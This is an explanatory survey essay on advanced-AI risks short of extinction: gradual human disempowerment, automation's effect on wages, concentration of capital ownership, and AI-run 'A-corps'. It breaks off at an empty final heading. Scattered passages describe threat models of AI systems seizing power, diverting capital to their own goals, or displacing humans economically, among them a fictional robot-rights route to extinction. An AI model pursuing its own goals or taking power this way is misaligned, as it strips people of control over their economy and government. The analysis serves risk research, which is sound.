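# Risks from advanced AI short of extinction: economic power, decision-making and human purpose

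## Bad outcomes in which humanity survives: the basic ideas

Researchers associate advanced artificial intelligence (AI) with the risk of human extinction, but also with outcomes that would leave people alive, and perhaps comfortable, while doing lasting harm to humanity's position or way of life. The economy might stop depending on people, institutions might stop responding to them, or their lives might lose their purpose. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers disagree about whether any of this will happen and how bad it would be.

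Some decades from now, a rich country might have machines doing nearly all the work, from surgery to road-building, and every adult might receive enough income to live well. Elections would still take place on schedule, and the winning party would take office. But each new government would find that the AI systems running the departments and firms already had plans better than anything a minister could draft, and that overriding them would make the country fall behind its neighbours. The plans would therefore go ahead, and after thirty years of honest elections the country would be exactly where it would have been if nobody had voted. *Gradual disempowerment*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a corporate version in which a board tries to change direction against the advice of its AIs and the share price plummets because the AIs' strategy was far better.

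It is reasonable to think at first that the people of this country have not lost much, since most people who have ever lived would gladly have swapped places with them. The case that their loss is serious starts from the idea of an existential catastrophe.

### Existential catastrophe is wider than extinction

An existential catastrophe is the permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential, by extinction or otherwise. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom divided such catastrophes into four classes based on "technological maturity", the point at which a civilisation has nearly all the productive power and control over nature it could ever have.

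- Human extinction: humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never gets there.
- Flawed realisation: humanity gets there, in a form that is dismal and beyond repair.
- Subsequent ruination: humanity gets there with good prospects and later ruins them for good.

The country with the pointless elections would be a flawed realisation if its course turned out badly and nobody could correct it. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) sorts the possibilities by what gets locked in, meaning what becomes practically impossible to reverse. This could be a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or what he calls an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives in a terrible form "with little or no value".

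Ord classifies dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want the world they live in, and the EA Forum's topic page on dystopia illustrates his categories. In an enforced dystopia, some people want it and impose it on the rest, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. In an undesired dystopia, nobody wants it. The page borrows an example from Scott Alexander in which everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and help kill anyone who breaks either rule. Everyone hates the system but obeys because the others would kill them for refusing. In a desired dystopia, most inhabitants are content, but something of great value is missing. Bostrom's example is a highly advanced civilisation of digital minds, none of which is conscious.

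This last category makes the concept awkward, because what counts as missing depends on a moral theory. According to the EA Forum page, a world in which everyone lived forever like the most privileged citizens of today's richest countries might be a dystopia under classical utilitarianism, because much more happiness was attainable. Many readers will see that as a reason to distrust the word. Whether the voting country belongs on the list depends on how valuable human control is, which no definition can settle. Greaves shows in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that the definition is also open, since one can measure the loss in potential or in expected value, and judge it before or after the event. If the voting country has a one in ten chance of regaining control, its potential is intact because the good future remains possible, but it may have lost most of its expected value.

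Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, offer a stricter test. They count permanent disempowerment as an existential endpoint beside extinction and irreversible collapse, on two conditions. People must have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course, and no realistic means of restoring it may remain. Prosperity doesn't rule it out. Heavy dependence on machines, or a temporary loss of control, doesn't establish it, because people who delegate a decision can often take it back. They also do some useful bookkeeping. Let E be the event that humanity reaches any of the three endpoints, and let C be a civilisation-scale disaster in which AI plays a part. Then

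P(E) = P(E and C) + P(E and not C).

An estimate based only on how likely a disaster is, and how likely humanity would be to recover from it, covers P(E and C) but treats the other term, the probability of E without a disaster, as zero. The voting country belongs in that other term because no disaster happened there. Sienicki and Sienicki give no number for either term. They argue that a claim of permanence needs its own evidence, in addition to evidence of harm.

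### Three things people could lose

The example of the voting country combines three losses that can occur separately: the loss of economic dominance, of authority over decisions, and of identity and purpose.

Humans have economic dominance when their work, ownership and demand determine most of what an economy produces. Suppose AI-run firms came to trade mainly with one another, building power stations and data centres for other AI-run firms, until households accounted for only a small share of total spending. Humans would have lost economic dominance, but they would still have authority if a human parliament could license, tax or close any of these firms and its orders took effect.

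People can also lose authority over decisions while keeping their economic role, and this loss wouldn't show up in wages. Nurses, bricklayers and shopkeepers might keep their jobs because customers prefer people, and families might keep their savings and shares. Meanwhile, judges, loan officers and ministers might sign whatever an AI system recommends because they can't follow its reasoning well enough to refuse.

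Losing purpose is different from losing economic power or control over decisions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes "ikigai risk", named after the Japanese word for what makes a life worth living. In this scenario, people are safe and materially comfortable, but machines outperform them at every task that used to give life meaning, including art and research. Even if citizens owned the machines and parliament really did command them, a mathematician with dividends and a vote that counts could see no reason to prove another theorem. Conversely, a medieval monk who owned nothing and governed nobody may have had few doubts about his purpose.

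Losses of economic power, decision-making and purpose may well worsen one another, but evidence that one will happen does not by itself show that the others will. A good deal of writing on the subject moves from falling wages to the end of self-government without giving separate evidence for the second.

The first two losses are forms of disempowerment, which means losing the ability to command resources or influence outcomes. Disempowerment is relative when people stay well off in absolute terms but their share of influence shrinks. It is absolute when they can no longer secure even basic needs or freedoms. European aristocrats lost power as a class during industrialisation, but many lived no worse, so their disempowerment was relative. The voters in the rich country are in the same position as long as the income keeps arriving.

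### Takeovers, coups and unemployment

These scenarios are easy to confuse with similar ones, such as AI takeover. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, reserves that term for cases in which AI systems actively seize power. A takeover might leave people alive, so it can end in the same place as the voting country, but particular AI systems are responsible for it and it usually happens at an identifiable time. The hypothesis of gradual disempowerment is that humans lose control as AI replaces them step by step, with no coordinated seizure at any point.

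In a coup that relies on AI, a person such as a general or a company director uses the systems to take control from everyone else, which is power concentration. Humanity as a species still controls civilisation, although billions of people have no say. Bales calls the species' loss of influence over civilisation "disenfranchisement", and his definition excludes rule by the whims of one human dictator.

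Ordinary unemployment is the mildest of the related outcomes. Grey and Segerie class mass unemployment from automation as a catastrophic risk, meaning one that affects roughly a tenth or more of the world's people but allows eventual recovery. Governments can respond with taxes, retraining and redistribution. Unemployment belongs here only if the ability to respond disappears along with the jobs.

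Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that the gradual route would be so quiet. He objects that its best-known versions include only feedback that makes matters worse, so societies slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas real people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. He thinks the mere expectation of very advanced AI could cause a social rupture before the technology arrives. This is a fair criticism of any story told as inevitable, including that of the voting country, where someone would probably start a movement within thirty years. It doesn't show that the movement would win, and Jedlička offers his historical parallels as aids to thought rather than as predictions.

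### Why more power for AI need not mean less for people

AI systems can gain power without people losing any, because power is not a fixed stock. Bales distinguishes power over someone, which is the ability to get them to do what they otherwise wouldn't, from power to do things, which is the capacity to carry out a broad range of actions. He calls power over someone domination when it is illegitimate, and domination always has a victim. Power to do things doesn't need one. For example, a researcher who cures cancer grows rich and so gains power to do things, and the patients gain it too because they can get on with their lives.

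The standard argument that AI systems will acquire power uses "power" to mean the capacity to act. Money, technology and energy help with almost any goal, so a system that pursues goals has a reason to gather them. Even if we add the premise that domination harms the dominated, it doesn't follow that humans will be disempowered. The argument needs a further step to reach that conclusion, and Bales examines two.

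AI systems might take power over people to use their labour or to stop them interfering. Bales argues that this would plausibly require systems in a "Goldilocks zone", strong enough to overpower people but not so strong that human work is useless to them and human resistance harmless. The argument is simplest if force serves the systems better than trade, though Bales allows that they might also gain power over people by economic means. Alternatively, the systems might use up resources that people need, even if people aren't in their way. That danger is greatest if their goals have no natural stopping point, such as making as much money as possible, forever and by any means. The result could be what Bales calls incapacitation, in which people lose the capacity to build decent lives. It could also be disenfranchisement without incapacitation. In his example, humanity keeps most of the Earth's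 resources and flourishes there, while AI systems settle the rest of the galaxy and humans have no say in it.

Bales concludes that radical disempowerment is fairly likely if one grants very strong assumptions about AI, but that the arguments for those assumptions are speculative and the matter is unsettled. This seems right for AI takeover. His doubts are a weaker objection to gradual disempowerment, which doesn't require AI with boundless goals because competition between human institutions is enough to drive it.

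People can also lose control without any machine gaining it. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Achieving them requires people to repeatedly sense what is going on, decide, intervene, and check again. If machine-written reports swamped a statistics office until ministers could no longer tell whether the economy was growing, the ministers would have lost control of the economy, though no AI system would have gained it.

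### Aligned with whom?

An AI system is aligned when it does what a stated party wants, so a system that helps a general seize the capital is aligned with the general. People often leave out the party and speak of "aligned AI" as if it meant good AI. Grey and Segerie would class the general's case as misuse, where people deliberately use AI to do harm, and keep "misalignment" for systems whose goals depart from human intentions. Chin and colleagues similarly treat control as relative to who holds it and at what level.

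The level matters even with one well-meaning owner. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest* describes a hypothetical firm, Hammer Co., whose chief executive has known the workers' families for years and doesn't want to fire anyone. A rival buys robots that make hammers faster and far more cheaply. Customers want cheap hammers, so the chief executive fires everyone and buys the robots too. Each robot does exactly what its owner asks, but together the robots help leave the town without jobs, an outcome neither owner need have wanted.

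Even complete success at alignment would address only some of these worries. Machines that reliably obeyed their owners wouldn't seize power for themselves, but they would make a coup easier for whoever owned enough of them, and they wouldn't stop the race between hammer companies. Aligning them with humanity as a whole would be difficult, because humanity has no single set of wants and no agreed way of forming one.

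### An old worry and the current machines

This worry predates the computer. In 1863 Samuel Butler, an English writer then farming sheep in New Zealand, published a letter called *Darwin among the Machines*. He supposed that machines would evolve until people were to them what horses and dogs are to people. He accepted that people might well live better that way, but still called for every machine to be destroyed. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), the mathematician Norbert Wiener compared the automatic machine to slave labour and warned that anyone who competes with slave labour must accept its terms. In a 1960 essay he described what is now called the alignment problem, warning that people who start a machine they can't easily interrupt had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want.

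In 2024 Bales listed tasks at which AI already far exceeded people, including playing various games, predicting the structure of proteins and quickly turning written prompts into pictures and text. He added that systems that seem superhuman can fail in ways no human would. CBS News now lists frontier mathematics, hard science, coding, writing, art and music among the fields in which AI increasingly excels, and suggests that models may soon be better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. This is a journalist's summary, not a measurement. CBS News also says that advances in robotics could lead to robots that outdo people at packing boxes, building houses and mining.

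## What human labour is worth when machines can do the same work

Machines have been taking over human work for more than two centuries, and wages in industrial countries have risen enormously in that time. The usual explanation is that each machine did only part of a job. Suppose a builder spends half the week digging foundations and half framing houses. An excavator that does the digging in almost no time lets the builder frame all week and finish twice as many houses, so an hour of the builder's time is worth more. The excavator raises pay because houses still need frames and only people can build them. If a machine can frame houses too, the builder has no other part of the job to move to.

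Some workers lost out even when machines did only part of their work. Planet Money's *'Pro-worker AI,' streaming fatalities, and other fascinating new economic studies* (2026) gives the example of taxi drivers, whose knowledge of their cities lost value when smartphone maps let less skilled drivers into the trade. Lawyers gained, because research databases and word processors sped up the work that earned them most. According to *What work can robots do?* (2026), a study by the AI company Anthropic, wages and employment fell more over the past fifty years in American jobs more exposed to robots than in other jobs.

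The average wage rose even as the labour share, the fraction of national income paid for human work, fell. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, explain that a smaller share of a much larger total can be worth more, but that wages peak at some labour share and fall if it drops further. They estimate that the share is still above that level in the United States and eleven other industrialised countries, so further automation should raise pay. They attribute 16% of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling labour share. These estimates are good evidence about the next few steps of automation, but they can't show what happens when machines can do everything, because no country has come near that point.

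### The race between automation and capital

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model the approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as the ability of AI systems to perform every task that humans can. They first break work into "atomistic" tasks, much smaller than the items in a job description. Teaching an economics class, for example, involves recalling theories, preparing slides and reading the expressions on students' faces.

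They rank these tasks by complexity, preferably measured by how much computing a machine needs to do them. The ranking often differs from what people find hard. Adding two numbers takes a computer one operation, while walking over rough ground takes a great many. At any moment, either machines or people can do the tasks below a certain level of complexity, called the frontier, and only people can do those above it. The frontier rises exponentially, in line with past growth in computing power.

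New occupations change this picture less than one might expect. Prompt engineering, the job of writing instructions for AI systems, didn't exist a few years ago, but Korinek and Suh point out that it consists of old tasks such as defining a goal, reading a text and judging it. Once machines can do all the small tasks, they can also do any new job that combines them.

Producing anything requires all the tasks together, and more of one is a poor substitute for less of another. Let F be the share of tasks that machines can do, K the amount of capital (machines of all kinds) and L the number of workers. Firms spread the capital over the automated tasks and the workers over the rest. Labour is scarce as long as

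K/L > F/(1 − F),

which means that each automated task gets more capital than each human task gets labour. A worker then earns more than a unit of capital. When the inequality fails, there are more workers than the human-only tasks can absorb at that premium, so some of them work alongside machines on the same tasks and all of them earn what a machine would earn for the same output.

The table shows results from Korinek and Suh's equations for an economy with ten units of capital per worker and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, which makes the tasks moderately strong complements. Output and wages both equal 1 when machines can do none of the tasks.

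| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 100% | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

In Korinek and Suh's model, automation raises wages by putting plentiful machines to work on more tasks, which increases output, but it also lowers them by crowding workers into fewer tasks, which reduces the value of each additional hour. The gain in output has the larger effect at first, and the crowding does later. When the tasks are made stronger complements, wages rise until machines can do about 80% of tasks and soon afterwards fall by about 85%, a drop that workers could not foresee from past pay alone.

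The table holds the amount of capital fixed, but automation also makes capital more profitable, so people save more and build more of it. More machines per worker make labour scarce again and push wages up. Wages therefore depend on how quickly automation takes over the tasks still done by people and how quickly capital accumulation raises the value of the tasks that remain.

Capital accumulation cannot keep pace with automation if human tasks have a maximum complexity, as the brain's finite computing power suggests. Once machines can do the most complex tasks, adding machines can increase the amount done of every task, and no amount of saving can keep wages up. Korinek and Suh simulate full automation within 20 years and find that wages rise slightly, then collapse before machines can do every task. Output eventually grows at 18% a year. If full automation takes five years, wages collapse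 after about three. Their parameters imply that the wage falls by nearly two-thirds, from about 1.4 to 0.5 in the model's units.

If human tasks have no maximum complexity, people never run out of work, but their wages can still collapse. With Korinek and Suh's parameters, capital can grow by about 18% a year in the long run. If the share of tasks left to people shrinks faster than that, wages fall to the cost of using a machine for the same work. If the share shrinks more slowly, wages grow forever, and they grow fastest when it shrinks by 9% a year. In the "business-as-usual" simulation, the share shrinks by 1% a year, and output and wages grow at about 2%, much as they have in rich countries over the past century. In another simulation, machines quickly take over a large block of tasks but leave a long tail of more complex ones to people. Wages collapse, then begin to recover around the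 ninth year, once enough capital has accumulated.

Resources that people can't produce more of worsen these results. When Korinek and Suh add one, such as minerals, that receives a tenth of income, wages in the business-as-usual case peak after about 10 years and labour stops being scarce after 25. Automating research helps, because faster technical progress raises both wages and the income from machines. Korinek and Suh expect both effects to occur but don't combine them in one model.

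Which of these futures is likely depends on how complex the hardest human tasks are, which nobody has measured. The model shows that wages can rise during automation and still collapse later.

### Work that growth depends on

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) asks what people would still do if AGI arrived and computing power then grew without limit. He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work is essential to growth, so without more of it, either output stops growing or the price of that work rises without limit. Likely examples are producing energy, advancing science and feeding people. Supplementary work is valuable, but the economy can keep growing without more of it. Restrepo suggests crafts, hospitality, literature and perhaps academic economics as examples.

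He proves that machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, though people may keep some supplementary work to themselves. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, output becomes

Y = A × (Q + H),

where Q is the economy's stock of computing power, H is the computing power it would take to replace every worker and A is the output from one unit. Before AGI, people and computers multiply each other's output, so better computers make people more valuable. Afterwards they only add to it. A worker contributes as much as the computing power that could replace them, and no more, however rich the economy becomes.

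Labour's share of income is therefore H/(Q + H), which approaches zero as Q grows. Supplementary work doesn't prevent this, because firms would automate it if its wage rose above the cost of automating it. Restrepo concludes that people keep earning a wage, but that it stops rising with the economy. He doesn't conclude that they become useless.

The transition could be smooth or rough. If AI can already do a job but computing power is scarce, machines take over gradually, starting with the tasks that need the least computing, and total wages rise along the way. If computing power is plentiful but the right software doesn't exist yet, employment in a task can vanish as soon as someone writes that software. Workers with a skill that machines still lack can earn a large premium, but they lose it all at once when software takes over their last task.

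### Comparative advantage and the price of a meal

Many economists would object, based on David Ricardo's nineteenth-century theory of trade, that people will always have something worth doing. A surgeon who types faster than any secretary still hires one, because an hour spent typing is an hour not spent on surgery. The secretary has a comparative advantage in typing despite being worse at it. AI systems would likewise be more useful elsewhere than in some of the work they could take from people. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, discuss a version of this argument in which AGI is to humans as humans are to ants. Trade might still be useful in that case, because even a superior system gives up other work whenever it does a menial job.

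This is a good argument that trade would continue, but it doesn't establish how much people would earn from it. Suppose an AI-run kitchen costs $2 an hour and cooks 10 meals an hour, so each meal costs $0.20, excluding ingredients. A person who cooks one meal an hour can then earn at most $0.20 an hour, because customers would buy from the machine if the person charged more.

Now suppose such systems are scarce and each could earn $500 an hour designing drugs. Nobody would rent one out to cook for less than that, so a machine-cooked meal would cost $50, and a human cook could charge up to $50 if diners were willing to pay it. Comparative advantage protects the cook very well in this case, but a price of $500 an hour also gives firms a strong reason to build more systems. As they do, the added systems move into lower-paid work, and the hourly price falls towards the cost of running another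 copy. When it reaches $2, the cook can again charge no more than $0.20 a meal. The cook may still have a comparative advantage in cooking over drug design, but it no longer pays a living wage at today's prices.

Restrepo makes the same point using Ricardo's theory of trade. When a very large country trades with a small one, the large country produces both goods and its costs set their relative price. The small country can still sell its goods, but only at that price. With enough computing power, AI would be in the large country's position and human workers in the small one's, so people could still sell their work, but only at a price set by AI's costs.

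By Restrepo's figures, replacing all human labour would take far more computing power than exists today, if replacing a worker takes as much computing as a brain does. He cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second, or roughly 10^26 to 10^28 for eight billion people. He puts the peak capacity of all existing computers at 10^21, which would have to double between 16 and 23 times to equal the human total. These figures probably overstate people's advantage, because a machine rarely has to imitate a whole brain to do a job such as adding two numbers.

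A wage of $0.20 an hour is not as bad as it sounds if a meal also costs $0.20. The cook can still buy one meal with an hour's work, which is as much as the cook could produce alone. Restrepo argues more generally that AGI can't reduce total wages below what they were without it. If it did, workers could set up a zone without AI, produce as they did before and earn their old wages there.

That guarantee covers workers as a group, so workers in individual trades can still lose. It is also weaker than it looks, because Restrepo uses a comparison economy with no computing power, in a model where people and computers are the only scarce inputs. The wage floor in Korinek and Suh's model is similarly weak, because it equals the wage in an economy where machines can do nothing. Today's workers earn far more than that because they work with a great deal of capital.

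A real zone without AI would also need land, energy and materials, and would have to compete with the AI economy for them. If data centres bid up the price of land, a cook who can still afford meals may be unable to afford a room. Restrepo accepts that his argument fails when such resources are scarce. He replies that AI would help expand their supply, and that people would receive the higher rents because they own the land, but this income would not go to tenants who own no land.

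### How better technology could make later generations poorer

Restrepo takes growth in computing power as given, and Korinek and Suh assume a household that plans over an endless future and saves accordingly. *Robots Are Us*, a working paper by Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues (2015, revised 2018), instead models people who live for two periods, work only in the first and leave nothing to their children. Economists call this an overlapping-generations model because each generation of young workers lives alongside a generation of retired ones.

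The economy produces two things. "Corn" stands for goods that machines can make and requires capital and software code. "Prayers" stand for personal services and require human labour. Low-tech workers can only provide prayers, while high-tech workers choose between prayers and writing code. The stock of code changes according to

code now = d × code a generation ago + new code,

where d is the fraction of old code that still works. If d is zero, all code is new. Some of the simulations use a d of 0.7 over a period of 30 to 40 years. If each generation then writes the same amount, the stock settles at 3.3 times what one generation writes, and 70% of it is the work of earlier generations. Young coders are competing with the retired and the dead.

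When d rises, owning code becomes more valuable, so demand for coders jumps. High-tech workers leave the prayer sector for better-paid coding, which raises pay in the prayer sector too. The young save part of their higher earnings, the savings become new capital, and income rises further. Then the stock of old code catches up with demand and coders' wages fall, leaving the young with less to save. Only the young save, and the retired spend what they have before they die, so each generation has to replace the capital stock from its own wages. If wages fall far enough, capital shrinks so much that output ends up below its starting level, even though the technology is better. Later generations are then worse off than if the improvement had never happened, although earlier ones gained from it.

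This requires particular conditions. In the model, the young save a fixed fraction of their income, even when scarce capital pushes up interest rates. Benzell and colleagues say that the decline wouldn't occur if families cared about their descendants and saved for them, and that it is less likely if the young save a lot or if code can easily replace hardware. Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda (2015) study a related model in *Robots* and also find that harm is more likely when saving is low. In some versions of the model, small improvements in robots reduce long-run welfare while large ones increase it, and policies that redistribute income between generations can ensure that every generation gains.

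Kotlikoff defends these assumptions in *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?* by arguing that real generations look after themselves. He says he can find hardly any evidence of widespread saving for descendants in advanced Western economies, and he attributes much of the optimism in other models of automation to their assumption that households care about their descendants. He also reports that one journal after another rejected *Robots Are Us* as too conjectural.

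The journals had a point if they read the paper as a forecast, because in reality companies reinvest their profits and the owners of valuable code are rich enough to save even if wages fall. But the model still refutes the common assumption that better technology must make a society richer in the long run.

### What machines might leave to people

All these results depend on how complete automation is. If machines can't do even one essential task, that task can become very valuable because it limits the rest of production. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, call such tasks weak links and argue that they restrain explosive growth. Restrepo's proof doesn't apply to a bottleneck task that machines can never do, and such a task keeps wages rising in Korinek and Suh's optimistic case.

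Wages may not keep rising for everyone. In Korinek and Suh's model, when workers differ in skill, a shrinking group that can still do what machines can't earns more and more, while everyone else's pay falls to what it costs to have a machine do the same work. Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026) observe that junior work teaches people to do senior work, so automating it may disrupt the supply of experienced workers. That would make the remaining experienced workers more valuable but hurt people starting their careers.

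Physical work currently seems the hardest kind for machines to take over. Anthropic estimates that robots can already do three-quarters of physical tasks in the United States, though mostly in limited settings, but are cheap enough to compete with people in only 0.3% of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling at their past rate, that figure will take 40 years to reach 10%. Price therefore limits robots more than ability does, and AI could bring prices down faster by speeding up the design and production of robots.

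People also want some services because a human provides them. Restrepo doubts that this preference would survive a large enough difference in quality. He asks whether a parent would keep a sick child from the best medical care because it lacked "the human touch". Surely few would. But people still follow human chess champions decades after computers overtook them, and a wedding guest would not be happier if a better-informed machine replaced the friend who was getting married. If the human is part of what the customer is buying, computing power cannot supply that part, and Restrepo's cap on wages no longer holds.

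Such demand wouldn't need to be a large part of the economy. Suppose output is 100 and workers receive 66 of it. If output grows to 1,000 and buyers spend a tenth of it on services that only a human can provide, the workers who provide them receive 100. Workers' share of income has fallen from 66% to 10%, but together they earn about 50% more than before. This depends on spending on human services keeping pace with the economy.

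Societies could also reserve some work for people by law or custom. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. Enough of them would keep wages growing even if machines could do everything. Little output is lost at first, but in a simulation where a planner slows automation to maximise wage growth, the economy eventually produces only a small fraction of what it could have. A country that did this alone would face the same pressure to automate as the hammer maker whose rival bought robots. Reserving these jobs for people may also be hard to justify. If AI judges proved much fairer than human ones, defendants would have a strong case for demanding them.

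People who sell services need customers who can pay. If most income goes to the owners of machines, the pay of waiters and musicians will depend on how many owners there are and how much they choose to spend on services from people. A thousand families with modest incomes from capital would eat at restaurants more often than one family with the same total income, because one family can eat only so many meals.

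## Whether owning capital or receiving transfers can replace wages

When a firm replaces its staff with AI systems and sells as much as before, the money that used to pay the staff goes to the firm's owners, to its suppliers, or to customers through lower prices. Most people today couldn't live on what they own, but humans collectively own almost everything, either directly or through companies, charities and states.

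*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes by the researcher Tom Davidson, gives the strongest economic reply to fears of disempowerment. Davidson accepts that people will stop earning wages. But he argues that if AI systems don't earn wages either, all income comes from capital, which humans own. The owners needn't understand the new economy, because a superhuman AI can invest for them. Competition doesn't force them to give property to AI systems either, because they can compete by letting the systems make as much money as possible without supervision and keeping the proceeds.

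Davidson also considers AI systems that are paid. Firms could quickly add AI workers by building more computers, which might push AI workers' pay down to the cost of running them and leave them nothing to save. If their pay stayed higher, governments could tax it at more than 50% and give the money to people.

This argument requires AI systems to be aligned with the people they invest for, at least enough not to sabotage them. Even then, owning capital would preserve humanity's total share of income without securing an income for most people. Davidson says only a small fraction of people would own enough capital to matter, and he expects economic power to become much more concentrated.

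### Which humans would own the machines

*Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) begins with the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because returns fell and wages rose as the rich accumulated machines. Once machines no longer need workers, accumulating more of them stops having this effect, and the owners' share of income can approach 100%.

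Current share ownership is then a rough guide to who would receive the income. In 2023 the wealthiest 1% of American households held 54% of the publicly traded shares owned by households, and the poorest 50% held 1%. Homes make up about half of that poorer group's wealth, and Trammell and Patel argue that a cheap house is a particularly bad asset to own during automation because it plays no part in making computers, robots or energy. The firms likely to grow fastest are often private and closed to ordinary investors. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

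Differences in saving would widen the gap. Suppose two families each own $1 million and earn 20% a year. One spends half its income and the other a quarter, so their fortunes grow by 10% and 15% a year. After 50 years, the thriftier family is more than nine times as rich. Today, people without capital can work and save, and some found companies and become richer than the old families. Trammell and Patel point out that this turnover ends when machines that somebody owns do the entrepreneurs' work. A family that spent its capital could never earn it back. Poor countries would have a similar problem, because they have caught up with rich ones largely by bringing modern equipment to underused workers.

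Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) questions whether labour's share of income will fall to zero and whether a global progressive tax on capital is essentially the only way to contain inequality. The first doubt is reasonable, since people may keep paying for services that only a human can provide. Trammell and Patel themselves allow that people might still work, possibly for very high wages. But even if workers received a tenth of income, the distribution of the other nine-tenths would depend on who owned the machines.

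The technology analyst Ben Thompson makes a more basic objection, summarised in Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*. He sees a contradiction in supposing that AI does everything while property law stays the same. *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's reply to Trammell and Patel, objects more generally that economic arguments about AI often rest on unstated assumptions. Stable property rights are one of these assumptions, and both Davidson's argument and Trammell and Patel's depend on it.

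### Why ownership might not last

At the start of the Industrial Revolution, Europe's landed aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, but within 100 to 200 years they had become relatively unimportant. Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, expects humans to lose their economic position to AI in a similar way, even if the transition is peaceful and humans initially own everything.

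Part of his explanation is that the valuable capital changed from farmland to factories and railways. An aristocrat could in principle have bought a share of everything new, as people now try to do with index funds, which hold shares in many large companies. But much of the growth came from firms that began with a small loan and expanded by reinvesting their profits, so outsiders had little chance to buy in. Index funds miss most new firms today for the same reason.

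Landlords also knew too little to capture the gains from industry. A landlord knew what a field of wheat would yield and could charge a tenant farmer nearly all of the surplus. If a manufacturer wanted the same field for a mill, the landlord couldn't tell what the mill would earn, so the manufacturer kept what it earned above the rent. Millidge expects independent AI systems to profit from the same advantage over human investors. If even 1% of human capital passed to them in each round of growth and none came back, humans would own less than half after 69 rounds.

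In replies on the forum LessWrong, one reader objects that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Millidge can accept this, because he expects humans to grow richer while their share shrinks. A stronger objection, in another reply, is that people with well-aligned AI advisers would know as much as any independent AI system. They would be like aristocrats who had 80% of the capital and also had 80% of the industrialists working devotedly to enrich them.

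The analogy has another weakness. The manufacturers who overtook the landlords were people, and the law let them keep their profits. An AI system has no such right today, so what it earns belongs to its owner. Millidge says incumbents probably capture less than half of new value in today's economy, but the rest goes to other humans. He concedes that firms have little direct reason to build AI systems that work for themselves. He thinks such systems are more likely to come from mistakes, hostile people, or firms granting their systems a little more autonomy each year.

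Owners could also lose control of a business while keeping legal title to it. Shareholders already know far less than managers about what happens inside a company, and someone who owns a small share of each of 500 companies has little reason to study any of them. AI managers would be faster and better informed than human ones, and they might work in industries their investors don't understand at all. Millidge therefore suspects that humans could pass the practical point of no return long before they lost ownership. Davidson would answer that owners could ask truthful AI assistants to explain what was going on. That would expose a dishonest manager, but it wouldn't help much if the honest explanation was too complicated for the owner to judge.

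Finally, a government could take the property. Shares are worth something only while courts and police enforce the owner's rights. Expropriation is already a risk, but wages limit the damage. A worker who loses all their savings can still earn next month's rent, while someone who lives entirely on dividends would have no income left. These owners' income would therefore depend on whether the state kept protecting citizens whose work it no longer needed.

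### Property for AI systems

Davidson's argument would be weaker if the law allowed AI systems to own property. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) includes a fictional scenario in which people befriend their household robots, campaign for the robots' rights and eventually have them recognised as legal persons. The robots promise to give their earnings to charity and pay small dividends to their creators. The robots soon become the world's main producers and consumers, and stock markets rise or fall with industries in which robots serve robots. Critch and Tsimerman present the story as one route to extinction, not as a forecast.

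The legal scholars Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) make a more modest proposal in *How to Count AIs*. They want to create the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which identifiable humans would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. The owner would give an AI manager a secure digital key that let it spend the A-corp's money and sign its contracts. The manager could also issue limited permissions to other systems, such as authority to make purchases of up to $100. A court could hold the A-corp liable for damage even if it couldn't tell which of 17 identical copies of an AI had caused it.

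AI systems manage an A-corp but don't own it, so it formally fits Davidson's picture. But Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving A-corps to be the ones that guard their resources and pursue coherent goals, generally those of their AI managers. A human owner could take all the assets as dividends and close the company. If the company was doing well, though, the owner might gain more by letting the AI systems use some of the assets for their own goals, as a kind of salary. Salib and Goldstein discuss such arrangements in earlier papers on AI rights. Such a salary is the leak that Millidge describes, and the owner would have a good commercial reason to permit it.

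Arbel and colleagues respond to the objection that A-corps would hasten gradual disempowerment. They argue that without A-corps, the gains from automation might well go to the few companies that own the technology. They add that governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money, perhaps at less economic cost than taxing people, since AI systems may not choose leisure over work when taxed. Voters could also limit an A-corp's size or bar A-corps from critical industries. They also argue that AI systems with a lawful way to gain resources would have less reason to seize them. These points are sensible, but most assume that human voters still control the government.

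### A dilution example

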